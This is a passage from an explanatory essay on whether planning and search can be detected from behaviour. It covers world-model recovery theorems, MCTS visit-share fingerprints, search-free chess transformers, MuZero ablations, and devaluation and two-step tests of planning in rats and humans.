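The guarantee is weaker if the agent can choose randomly. A robot that tosses a coin before every bet always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its bets reveal nothing about the door. The extended theorem therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. In the door example with 25 trials, the error bound for a perfect agent rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

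Cifuentes also proves that bets on unbroken runs, like those in the experiment, are enough to recover the probabilities. The theorem therefore requires less of the agent, because a bet on runs covers only two sequences, while the original bet on 25 trials covers every possible order of successes and failures, more than 33 million sequences.

Oddly, the result for hidden states holds even if every room looks the same to the robot, so that it can't tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the robot can satisfy its goal by moving at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually push the kitchen door 25 times. The robot does its only "reasoning" when it makes the opening bet. It may even achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

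This result depends on defining the goals by the true states. If all rooms look alike and the goals are defined only by what the robot observes, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the policy. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

Nayebi defines success by what the agent observes and reaches a different conclusion. Low failure rates no longer guarantee that an observer can recover the hidden transitions, but they do constrain the agent's memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end opens nine times in ten in one and one time in ten in the other. A robot that bets well on both doors must retain something about which corridor it entered. This is the more relevant result for an agent whose goals concern only what it can observe, but it shows only that the robot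 stores information and doesn't imply that it simulates anything.

### Changed environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies how agents cope when the environment changes. Each agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, that does not affect the environment. Someone intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value or reversing it, and the agent has to decide well under the new conditions. If it does so for a large enough set of interventions and random mixtures of them, an observer can recover a causal model of which variables influence which, and with what probabilities.

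The method again looks for the point at which a decision flips. Suppose a control panel has two lights, A and B, that usually go on together. The agent may bet that B is on, winning one point if it is and losing one if it isn't, or decline and get nothing. The observer tells the agent that with probability q someone has forced B on, and that otherwise someone has forced A on and left B alone. If p is the chance that B is on when someone forces A on, the bet is worth

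q + (1 − q)(2p − 1).

An agent that begins to accept at q = 1/3 reveals that p is 0.25. The observer can then repeat the test with A forced off. If the agent still begins to accept at the same q, A has no influence on B.

The theorem covers almost all decision problems of this kind, except those where the numbers balance exactly. For agents slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem does not cover a robot that walks around and changes its surroundings, but the 2025 theorem does.

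An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in a fixed one. If lights A and B always change at the same step, an agent can plan perfectly from the probability of each combination without knowing which light controls the other. It needs to know which one is in control only if someone interferes with one of them. Neither kind of knowledge is enough to answer the question the poker player asked after she folded. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities do not, in general, determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

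### Encoding a model without using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the existence of a world model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The extraction procedure takes only the policy as input, so it returns the same world model for any two systems that make the same choices, even if one simulates the future and the other doesn't.

A robot can make the best possible choice in every bet without planning, by following a stored table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. For bets on 25 trials, there are 25 useful thresholds, from 0 to 24, so a table with 50,000 entries can store the better opening action for every bet. Another 380 entries give the action to take in each state to reach each other state. An observer can recover the transition probabilities from this robot's choices as accurately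 as from a planner's. Yet the robot chooses its opening action by reading one entry, without predicting what will happen or comparing the alternatives.

The table handles only the bets, which is all that the proof requires. No one could store answers to every goal up to depth 51, because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that could pursue them all would have to compute its answers, and the obvious way is to calculate them from a world model. This is a reasonable argument that very general agents plan, but it goes beyond what anyone has proved. A network distilled from a planner (trained to copy its choices) might generalise to new goals through shortcuts that nobody has described. If it copied the choices closely enough to keep the failure rate low, the theorem would apply to it with the same error bound.

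Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that training can't produce such an agent without also producing a policy that encodes a world model. It doesn't follow that the agent uses that model to plan each choice. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists several ways an agent can benefit from knowledge of the world. It can plan when choosing an action, practise on simulated experience during training, or act directly through a learned policy. Only the first involves simulating alternatives before each action.

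Richens and colleagues also infer that any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its policy is a function of those activations. This holds for the activations across all goals taken together, but on a single bet the table produces just "left" or "right", which isn't enough to recover the door's probability. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a researcher who examines one run of a network will find a world model, let alone a search that uses it.

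A theorem of the kind Garrabrant asked about would let us infer search as well as a world model. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* includes an offer of $5,000 for a precise statement and a proof. The table meets every condition used in Richens and colleagues' proof, so such a theorem would need a further premise, perhaps a limit on the system's size or response time.

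## Whether Monte Carlo tree search leaves a mark on its output

An observer who suspects that a system uses a particular algorithm can look for a quirk that other methods lack, which is a narrower task than testing whether the system plans. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a promising candidate because it decides by counting visits. Each simulation adds one visit to one branch at the root, and a fixed formula determines which branch gets it. If the formula produces a recognisable pattern of moves, an observer might be able to detect it from the moves alone.

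### From the selection formula to the visit shares

At each node, AlphaZero's search follows the action a with the highest score:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the value estimate, P(a) the prior, n(a) the number of visits to the action so far, and N the number of visits to all actions at that node. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. As N grows, √N slowly raises the score of every action the search has rarely visited.

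Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out how this rule divides the visits. With K actions, they define an action's visit share as

(1 + n(a)) / (K + N).

The extra 1 avoids division by zero, and AlphaZero itself uses n(a)/N. They prove that the visit shares approximate the solution of an optimisation problem, which is to find the probabilities y(a) that maximise

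Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ × Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)), where λ = c√N / (K + N).

The first sum is the expected value of choosing with those probabilities. The second, known as a KL divergence, is zero if the probabilities equal the prior and grows as they move away from it. This is called regularised policy optimisation: improve the policy, but pay a price for departing from the old one. The price λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, which is why the prior matters less as the search goes on. The exact solution is

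y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nothing in this formula requires a record of which action received which visit.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) explains the solution intuitively as the division of visits at which all actions have the same selection score, α. The search always visits the action with the highest score, and each visit lowers that score, so the scores tend to converge.

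Grill and colleagues also bound the error. If the solution stays fixed during the search, no visit share differs from it by more than

(K − 1) / (K + N).

The selection rule never visits an action whose share is already above its target, so an action can overshoot by at most one visit, or 1/(K + N). The shares add up to 1, so an action can fall short by no more than the total overshoot of the other K − 1 actions. The proof needs more than fixed value estimates, because λ also changes with N. In a real search the value estimates change too, so the bound is a useful guide but isn't guaranteed to hold.

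### A search with 97 simulations

A small example shows how close the two come. Its numbers don't come from Grill and colleagues. Suppose a search runs 97 simulations over three actions with fixed values, with c = 1. Then λ is √97/100, or about 0.098, and α is about 0.537. Applying the selection formula 97 times gives the visits in the table.

| Action | Prior | Value | Exact solution | Visits | Visit share |
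|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.146 | 14 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.809 | 79 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 4 | 0.05 |

The largest difference is 0.009, well within the bound of 2/100 = 0.02, even though the exact solution changed during the search. After ten simulations, it gave B only 0.62.

Because K + N is 100, the visit shares are multiples of 1/100. (Under AlphaZero's own convention they would be multiples of 1/97.) The exact solution has no such restriction, and this difference might reveal the search if the system chooses its move at random in proportion to the visit shares and an observer can give it the same position repeatedly. A rival program that samples from the exact solution would play B with a frequency of 0.8086. To show that this is not a multiple of 1/100, the observer has to distinguish it from 0.81, which takes roughly 280,000 queries by the usual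 sample-size calculation. Distinguishing it from 0.80, the share that the search actually produces, takes only about 8,000, but the observer must already know the priors, the values and c to know which two numbers to compare.

Even that assumes the system chooses moves in proportion to their visit counts. AlphaZero in match play would always take B, the most-visited move, so its choices would not reveal the visit shares. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that MuZero samples its moves after raising each visit count to the power 1/T, where T is an adjustable "temperature". With T = 0.5, B's probability in the example would be 0.967, and the move probabilities would no longer be whole hundredths.

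If a system reports its output probabilities, the observer doesn't need all those queries, but the fingerprint is still weak evidence of tree search, because any program can produce similar fractions by rounding its probabilities to two decimal places. A system can also search a tree without producing the fingerprint. Grill and colleagues built a version of AlphaZero that samples its moves from the exact solution to the optimisation problem that visit counts approximate, so its probabilities aren't restricted to fractions of the total visit count.

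An observer who knew the priors and the values could use the shape of the distribution to tell Grill and colleagues' solution from a softmax, in which an action's probability falls exponentially as its value drops. The softmax would have been the solution if their penalty had measured the divergence in the opposite direction. With the numbers above, it gives 0.07, 0.92 and 0.01, and about 50 queries would separate 0.92 from 0.81. But the observer doesn't know the priors or the values, and for a single position some choice of them fits any output. If all the values are equal, for instance, the exact solution is the prior, so a plain network that outputs 0.146, 0.809 and 0.045 in one forward pass matches the formula perfectly.

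### Where the values come from

Evaluating Grill and colleagues' formula for MCTS still requires searching, because the search produces the values Q(a) that the formula uses. Their result removes only the need to count visits at the end.

The choice made by Frankston and Howard's own algorithm depends on tree search, but visit counts are unimportant to it. The algorithm doesn't use the selection formula. It distributes simulations according to the prior, then works back from the leaves of the tree to the root, computing the exact solution at each node. In their toy example, going left ends the game with a reward of 1, while going right leads to a further choice between −3 and 2. A program that treated the later choice as a coin toss would value going right at −0.5 and go left. Their program first solves the later choice, giving the 2 a probability of 0.996. It therefore values going right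 at 1.98 and goes right with a probability of 98.4 per cent.

A network could supply the values instead. A programmer could put the estimates from Ruoss and colleagues' move-scoring network into the exact solution, along with a prior from another network. The resulting program would have the output distribution of a tree search without building a tree during play. Whether it also played like a tree search would depend on how good the estimates were.

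### Networks trained to copy a search

AlphaZero trains its policy network to imitate its own search. After each search in training, it adjusts the network to bring the prior closer to the visit shares, so the network learns to reproduce any pattern in them. The network never quite matches the search, because the improved prior guides the next search, which then gives the network a better target.

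The search can also run separately from the network that copies it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, cite 2014 work in which Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues distilled a planner into a policy for Atari video games. The tree search ran offline, and the network then played in real time. Someone watching the network play would see choices shaped by the earlier search, even though no search was running.

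Ruoss and colleagues did something similar for chess on a much larger scale. Their training data contained 15.3 billion evaluations by Stockfish, at 50 milliseconds each, which amounts to about 8,864 days of computing. Only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions in their puzzles also appeared in the training data, so the networks can't have solved the puzzles by looking up stored positions. Their tournament shows how the copies compare with programs that search:

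| Program | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
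| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

In this tournament a threshold of 2450 would have sorted the programs perfectly. But the threshold would be an accident of which programs took part. Only 52 points separate Leela's value network from AlphaZero with search, which means that AlphaZero should score about 57 per cent against it, and on the puzzles the value network did slightly better. (The program built on the value network presumably searches one move deep, like the position-scoring transformer.)

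Strong play used to be better evidence of search. In 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* described methods that learn without a world model as "far from the state of the art" in chess and Go. The chess transformers don't exactly refute this, since they learned from a program that searches. But an observer who sees only the finished player can't see how it was trained, so to them strong chess is now much weaker evidence of search.

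The gap also depends on training details unrelated to search. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) changed how the network in Ruoss and colleagues' set-up learned from Stockfish's win percentages. The original training treated one narrow range of percentages as correct and all others as equally wrong. The new version gave partial credit to neighbouring ranges. This closed the gap in puzzle-solving between the largest transformer and AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues then adopted the method and used it to obtain their 95.4 per cent.

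Other networks learn without an engine to copy. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes one designed for playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it beats transformers of similar size from their own study while using less computation. In one of Monroe's examples, the position is a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. The network finds the only move that draws and correctly rates the position as a draw. The move looks planned, since a person would probably explain it by saying that no plan for the attacker works. Lin and colleagues report that a later Leela network, BT4, won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, using a single forward pass per move. They describe BT4 as playing at grandmaster level, but five games against one player of that strength are weak evidence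 for that. Neither result settles whether the network looks ahead inside its layers.

### Whether the remaining gap could be a test

Ruoss and colleagues describe three weaknesses of their transformers that an observer might try to use as signs that a program isn't searching.

The most obvious difference is that the transformers cannot detect repetition. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the transformers sometimes reach such draws by accident. This happens because they receive only the current position, while AlphaZero and Leela receive the whole game. A tree search that started from the current position alone would also have no record of earlier positions.

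Another is dithering in won positions. In one game, the smallest transformer could have forced mate in three moves but chose a line that mates in five. Because it has no memory of its earlier moves, it may then switch to another winning line, and sometimes it fails to win at all. The training data gave every forced mate the same score of 100 per cent, so the network did not learn to prefer shorter ones. A tree search that scored all certain wins equally would not prefer them either, so even a system that searches can look as if it has no plan. An observer might not see the dithering, because Ruoss and colleagues patched it for play against people and other programs. When the five best moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, their "searchless" program played whichever of the five Stockfish chose by searching.

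That leaves occasional tactical mistakes, which a chess master noticed in the games. They are the most plausible sign that a system does not search, since search is meant to catch them. But AlphaZero with a small search of 400 simulations failed 4.4 per cent of the puzzles, and the largest transformer failed 4.6 per cent, so a failed puzzle barely helps an observer tell the two apart.

Another problem with ratings is that they depend on the opponents. On the chess site Lichess, the largest transformer rated 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. This 596-point difference is larger than the 566 points Leela gained from searching in the tournament. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that programs would keep playing, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not share a common scale.

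An observer who has Leela's network and knows that a mystery player uses it can measure how much stronger the player is than the network alone. A gap of 566 points would be good evidence of search, because it would be hard to explain otherwise. If the player uses an unknown network, the observer has no baseline for measuring the gap.

### What the search contributes when MCTS is known to be there

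The test can also be run in reverse, by switching off the search in a program known to use MCTS and measuring how much its behaviour changes. Hamrick and colleagues did this with MuZero on eight tasks: three Pac-Man-like or adventure video games, Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. MuZero uses tree search for several purposes, and they removed each use separately. On their scale, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of the full program.

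| What MuZero uses full tree search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Computing what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, and the network keeps it afterwards. In a separate comparison that left out Go, full MuZero scored 7.4 points more than agents that acted without search. Only Go and Acrobot, in which the program swings up a two-part pendulum, benefited strongly from search after training. Sokoban did not, even though one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Similar scores don't prove that the program took the same actions with and without search, but an observer who judged by results would usually have very little evidence of whether it was searching.

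More search did not reliably improve performance. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625, the median score fell by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the learned world model accumulate over long simulations. Checking whether a system improves with more time would therefore have failed to detect search in this program, even though it certainly searches.

Poor performance in unfamiliar situations is weak evidence against search, even though a planner could in theory work out what it has never learned. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on up to 100 mazes and then tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and beyond that performance dropped sharply. Replacing the model with a perfect simulator of the game helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.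 The search relies on the network's priors and values to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the results, and those had not adapted to the new mazes.

Jinke He and colleagues examined MuZero's learned model in three simpler environments: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences actually earned. Predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate, but the error grew steadily with distance. The error was also larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose.

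MuZero's learned model limits what its search can discover. He and colleagues gave every action an equal prior, so the search had to explore without guidance, and replaced the network's value estimates with random play-outs inside the model. This search found good actions when it used a perfect model. With MuZero's learned model, it worked to some extent in the pole-balancing environment and failed completely in the other two. They conclude that the prior saves time and also keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model can predict.

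Their results are more favourable to search during play than Hamrick and colleagues' are. In all three environments, the full program did substantially better than its policy network alone throughout training. But when they restored the prior and kept the random play-outs, the search in Breakout never beat the policy network, however many simulations it ran. The full program's advantage there probably depends on the value network, which scores the positions at the edge of the tree. So even an observer who switched the search on and off and saw that it improved play could not infer that the program predicted the future well.

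## Behavioural tests of planning in people and animals

Psychologists test for planning in rats by changing the animal's situation, since they cannot switch off its planning the way Hamrick and colleagues switched off the search in MuZero. An animal that chooses by working out where its actions lead should adjust as soon as it learns that an outcome has become worse, whereas one that only repeats previously rewarded actions should carry on until the action itself has turned out badly.

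These tests grew out of an argument about rats in mazes, which Dolan and Dayan recount in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013). Stimulus-response theorists held that practice strengthens a connection between what a rat senses and what it does, while Edward Tolman held that the rat learns a map. Tolman's view was supported by rats that had explored a maze without reward. When a reward was later added, they learned the way to it faster than rats that were new to the maze. The rats that had explored must have stored something about the layout, but their faster learning doesn't show that they compared routes before setting off.

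### A food that loses its value

The standard test is outcome devaluation. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A comparison group got the pellets and injections at unrelated times. The first group came to eat fewer pellets. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered anything, and the first group pressed it less than the comparison group did.

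Because the lever delivered nothing, a rat had to combine two facts that it had never experienced together: the lever produces pellets, and pellets are now bad. If pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned directly that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and a mere habit would have weakened too.

The effect of devaluation depends on practice. In 1982 Adams reported that devaluation reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned 500. Researchers usually call the first pattern goal-directed and the second habitual, and identify them with model-based and model-free choice.

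*Stimulus control of habits* (2023) includes a check that devaluing a food has made rats stop wanting it. To devalue the pellets, rats were given half an hour with 15 grams of them and then an injection, over three days. In a test with no pellets to earn, the devaluation did not affect their pressing. A second test made pellets available again, because rats that dislike them should then press more slowly. Without this second test, a rat that keeps pressing might still want the food.

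Devaluation tests can reveal differences that are not visible in ordinary performance. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017) compared five rats working for sugar solution with five working for grain pellets. In this small sample, the two groups pressed at similar rates during training, but only the sugar group became insensitive to devaluation.

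Some results fall between those expected from planning and those expected from habit. In *Lecture 02*, a university handout, Butterfill (2022) discusses Dickinson's finding that rats press less for a devalued food but don't stop. He concludes that a goal-directed process and a habitual one guide the same action. This is plausible, but a rat that only partly disliked the food would also press less without stopping, even without a habit.

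Even a clear positive result shows only one step of look-ahead, since the rat need not compare several futures.

### The search for habits in people

Habits are much harder to produce in people, at least in a laboratory. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, describe a study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in which people pressed keys for two foods and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that food, but those trained for three days kept pressing for it. This matched the result in rats, but three later studies failed to reproduce it. One of them, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) by Sanne de Wit and colleagues, reports five failed attempts to induce habits.

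In the other two studies, most people didn't adjust their pressing, whether they had trained for one day or three. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later, or pressed because they were bored. They replaced the food with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Most of their 107 students adjusted, and it made no difference whether they had trained for one day (55 students) or three (52). People who had misunderstood the instructions were more likely to look habitual. In the data from the two earlier studies, too, habit-like pressing depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

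This is fairly strong evidence against the quick-habit reading, although the researchers had not planned the reanalysis. It doesn't show that people lack habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people respond habitually when they have to be fast but adjust when they have more time. Someone with a strong habit may therefore override it and pass an unhurried test. The other standard test reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test doesn't detect habits in people either.

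### The two-step task

Devaluation usually provides only one informative test per subject. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that repeats a similar test on every trial.

A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen 30 per cent of the time. Choosing B reverses these odds. Each screen offers two more symbols, and each of these four pays out with its own probability, which drifts between 25 and 75 per cent. The experimenters told participants that A and B each led mostly to one screen and that these odds would stay fixed, but did not say which symbol led to which screen.

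The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose a participant currently values A and B at 0.5 each, and on each screen values the better symbol at 0.5 and the worse one at 0.2. She chooses A, reaches the blue screen through the rare transition, picks the better symbol there and wins.

A simple model-free learner stores a value for A and moves it part of the way towards the reward, which counts as 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of A rises to

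0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

B is still worth 0.5, so the learner now prefers A. The calculation ignores the fact that the win came on the blue screen.

A model-based learner uses the same rule to raise the value of the winning blue symbol to 0.75. It then works out what A and B are worth from where they lead:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It now prefers B, because B is the more reliable way to reach the blue screen.

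Neither learner always takes the option with the higher value. If d is the value of A minus the value of B, the chance of choosing A again is 1/(1 + e^(−5d)). The factor of 5 and the learning rate of 0.5 are the settings that Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, gave their simulated planner. The same calculation for all four kinds of trial gives the chance of repeating the first choice:

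| Previous trial | Model-free | Model-based | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Rare transition, reward | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| Common transition, no reward | 22% | 38% | 28% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 22% | 62% | 36% |

The model-free learner responds only to the reward. A rare transition reverses the effect of the reward on the model-based learner. The mixture averages the two learners' values, with 39 per cent of the weight on the model-based ones.

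The 39 per cent weight is the median that Daw and colleagues estimated for their 17 participants, who each did 201 trials. Across the group, people repeated rewarded choices more often, but the effect of a reward also depended on whether the transition was common or rare. The effect of reward was positive in 14 of the 17 people and the interaction between reward and transition was positive in 10, but only 7 people showed both. The 39 per cent is a weight in an equation, and people who planned on some trials and followed a habit on others might well produce a similar figure.

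The participants did the task in a brain scanner. Researchers had usually attributed one signal in the ventral striatum to model-free learning, because it tracks the difference between expected and actual reward. Daw and colleagues found that this signal also reflected model-based values, and more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. They suggest that a planner may help train the habit system, which would then memorise the planner's choices and later repeat them without planning. This is much like distilling a search into a network, and in both cases an observer could mistake memorised choices for planning.

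The two-step task and devaluation seem to measure something in common. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) report in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* that people who rely more on model-based learning are less prone to habits in a devaluation test.

### Habits that look like planning

Planning brings little benefit in the original task. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the best model-free learner won on 55.8 per cent of trials and the best model-based learner on 55.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. Animals are unlikely to use a complicated strategy for so little gain, so researchers who wanted to test them needed a version with clearer rewards.

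Akam and colleagues simulated one such version. Common transitions occur 80 per cent of the time, and each screen has only one option. One screen gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. A planner now does better, winning on 64.9 per cent of trials, compared with 59.4 per cent for the simple model-free learner. But the model-free learner's choices now also show the supposed signature of planning, even though it still ignores the transitions.

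This happens because the learner's earlier preferences are related to what it sees next. Suppose the pink screen is currently the rich one, so A is the right choice. Rewarded common trials and unrewarded rare ones together make up 80 per cent of trials when the learner chooses A, but only 20 per cent when it chooses B. The learner also tends to prefer its choice more strongly when that choice is right, so these two kinds of trial tend to follow strong preferences. A learner with a strong preference will probably repeat its choice whatever happens, and an analyst who compares only successive trials will mistake this repetition for an effect of the transition.

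An earlier study had proposed correcting the analysis by adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices. When Akam and colleagues checked this on simulated data, the term removed the false sign of planning from the model-free learner. The planner's real sign of planning remained, but was about a third smaller. When the payout probabilities drifted instead of swapping, the term had to reflect how much better one screen was than the other, not just which was better. The correction also works for the fuller model-free learner described in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), where the stored value of the second choice helps to update the value of the first.

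Two other learners pass even the corrected test without planning. One follows a fixed rule: after a win on pink or a loss on blue, choose A, and otherwise choose B. In the worked trial above, it switches to B after the win on blue, as the planner tends to. An animal could learn this rule by ordinary reinforcement if it treated the last result as a cue, such as a light or a tone. An observer can detect this learner by looking more than one trial back, because those earlier trials affect a planner's choices but not this learner's.

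The other learner is harder to detect. It keeps a running estimate of which screen is richer, and chooses A if it estimates that pink is richer and B if blue is. It wins about as often as the planner, and its choices depend on earlier trials in much the same way. It stores something about the world, but it never predicts where A or B will lead. Akam and colleagues could distinguish it from the planner by fitting both models to ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas people usually do about 200 trials.

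Akam and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the human results, because participants do few trials and their instructions describe the real structure of the task, which encourages them to plan. The concern is more serious for highly trained animals and people. With enough training, doing a demanding second task at the same time no longer impairs people's seemingly model-based choices. One remedy is to occasionally switch which screen A usually leads to. A planner then only has to update its transition probabilities, but a fixed rule that picks a symbol according to which screen is richer no longer works. A more complicated set of rules could still work, but it would be harder to learn.

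### Planning that looks like habit

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take planning for habit. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), by Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, argues that this can happen when people plan with a wrong idea of the task. The two came to suspect this, according to their post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, when rewards in one of their experiments had a negative effect that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the task and rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes and effects. With the new instructions, all evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

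A small change to the worked example shows how an analyst can misclassify a planner. Suppose she treats results after rare transitions as flukes and learns from them at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5. After a common transition, a win raises the value of A relative to B by 0.10, and a loss lowers it by the same amount. After a rare transition, a win lowers it by only 0.02, and a loss raises it by 0.02. On average, then, winning makes her more likely to repeat her choice. An analyst would see both an effect of reward and an interaction, and would classify her as a mixture, even though she always worked out the values of A and B from where they lead.

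Feher da Silva and Hare also found signs of such misconceptions in data from earlier studies, which makes the 61 per cent that Daw and colleagues assigned to model-free learning hard to accept without qualification. The misconceptions may also make the agreement between the two-step task and devaluation weaker evidence, since someone who tends to misunderstand instructions could look habitual in both.

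Stored sequences of actions could also explain apparent habits. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed that people plan but may choose a whole sequence at once, just as someone decides to tie a shoelace and then does it without considering each loop. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain how this could look like model-free learning in the two-step task. A participant decides on "A, then the left symbol", lands on the blue screen by chance, presses left anyway and wins. If she notices the money but not the screen, she learns only that the sequence worked, so she repeats it, starting with A.

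Morris and Cushman tried to separate the two explanations by replacing the simple win or loss with payoffs from −5 to 5. They argue that people will then remember each payoff as belonging to a particular place. A planner who uses sequences would therefore prefer the symbol that usually leads to a place with a high payoff. In two experiments, people showed signs of choosing whole sequences, but they still repeated first choices that had led to high payoffs. Morris and Cushman conclude that people use both stored sequences and model-free learning. However, the argument depends on how participants represent the payoffs, and Feher da Silva and Hare would also expect an effect of reward from a planner with the wrong model.

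People may combine planning with habit. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual–goal-directed spectrum* (Mehdi Keramati and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people simulate a few steps and then rely on habit, using a stored value for whatever lies beyond, much as AlphaZero's search relies on its network's estimates. In a three-step task, people's choices fitted this account, and they planned less deeply under time pressure. A person who plans this way would respond at once to a change within her planning range but slowly to one beyond it, so she could pass one devaluation test and fail another without changing her method.

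### Planning depth in a board game

Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated how far ahead people plan in a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. They built a program that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a line, and searches the most promising continuations first. It also drops moves that look poor and sometimes misses a feature, as people do. The researchers fitted the program to each player's moves and measured how far ahead it searched. It searched further ahead for stronger players, both in the laboratory and among a very large number of people who played on their phones.

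Van Opheusden and colleagues directly measured the program's search depth, not the player's. An expert might recognise a strong pattern that the program's features leave out, and the program could then match the expert's move only by searching further. Some of the extra depth might therefore reflect better judgement of positions. They also used the program to predict response times and eye movements, which helps because a rival account based on stored patterns would have to explain these as well as the moves.

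Comparing models can reject a rival explanation only if someone has written it down as a model and it predicts choices worse. When Akam and colleagues simulated the learner that tracks the richer screen, the planner fitted its choices better than either standard model-free learner did. An analyst with only those three models would have wrongly concluded that this learner was planning. Adding the right model would have corrected the mistake, but nothing in the original comparison would have shown that one was missing.

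### Recordings from the hippocampus

Rats often pause where a maze divides and look back and forth. Dolan and Dayan report that rats that do this more learn better, and that the behaviour declines with practice, as one would expect if habit were replacing planning. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, eliminates this behaviour. People with hippocampal damage also have great difficulty imagining possible futures.

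Each place cell in the hippocampus is active mainly when the animal is in a particular place. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can work out which place the group represents, even when the rat is somewhere else. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that, while rats paused at a choice point, the represented place moved ahead of the animal, down one path and then the other. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found sequences of place-cell activity in resting rats that represented a path from the rat's position to a remembered goal. These sequences predicted the route the rat was about to take, even for combinations of start and goal that were new to it, which replay of a stored route could not easily explain. This is some of the best evidence that an animal represents a future path before following it.

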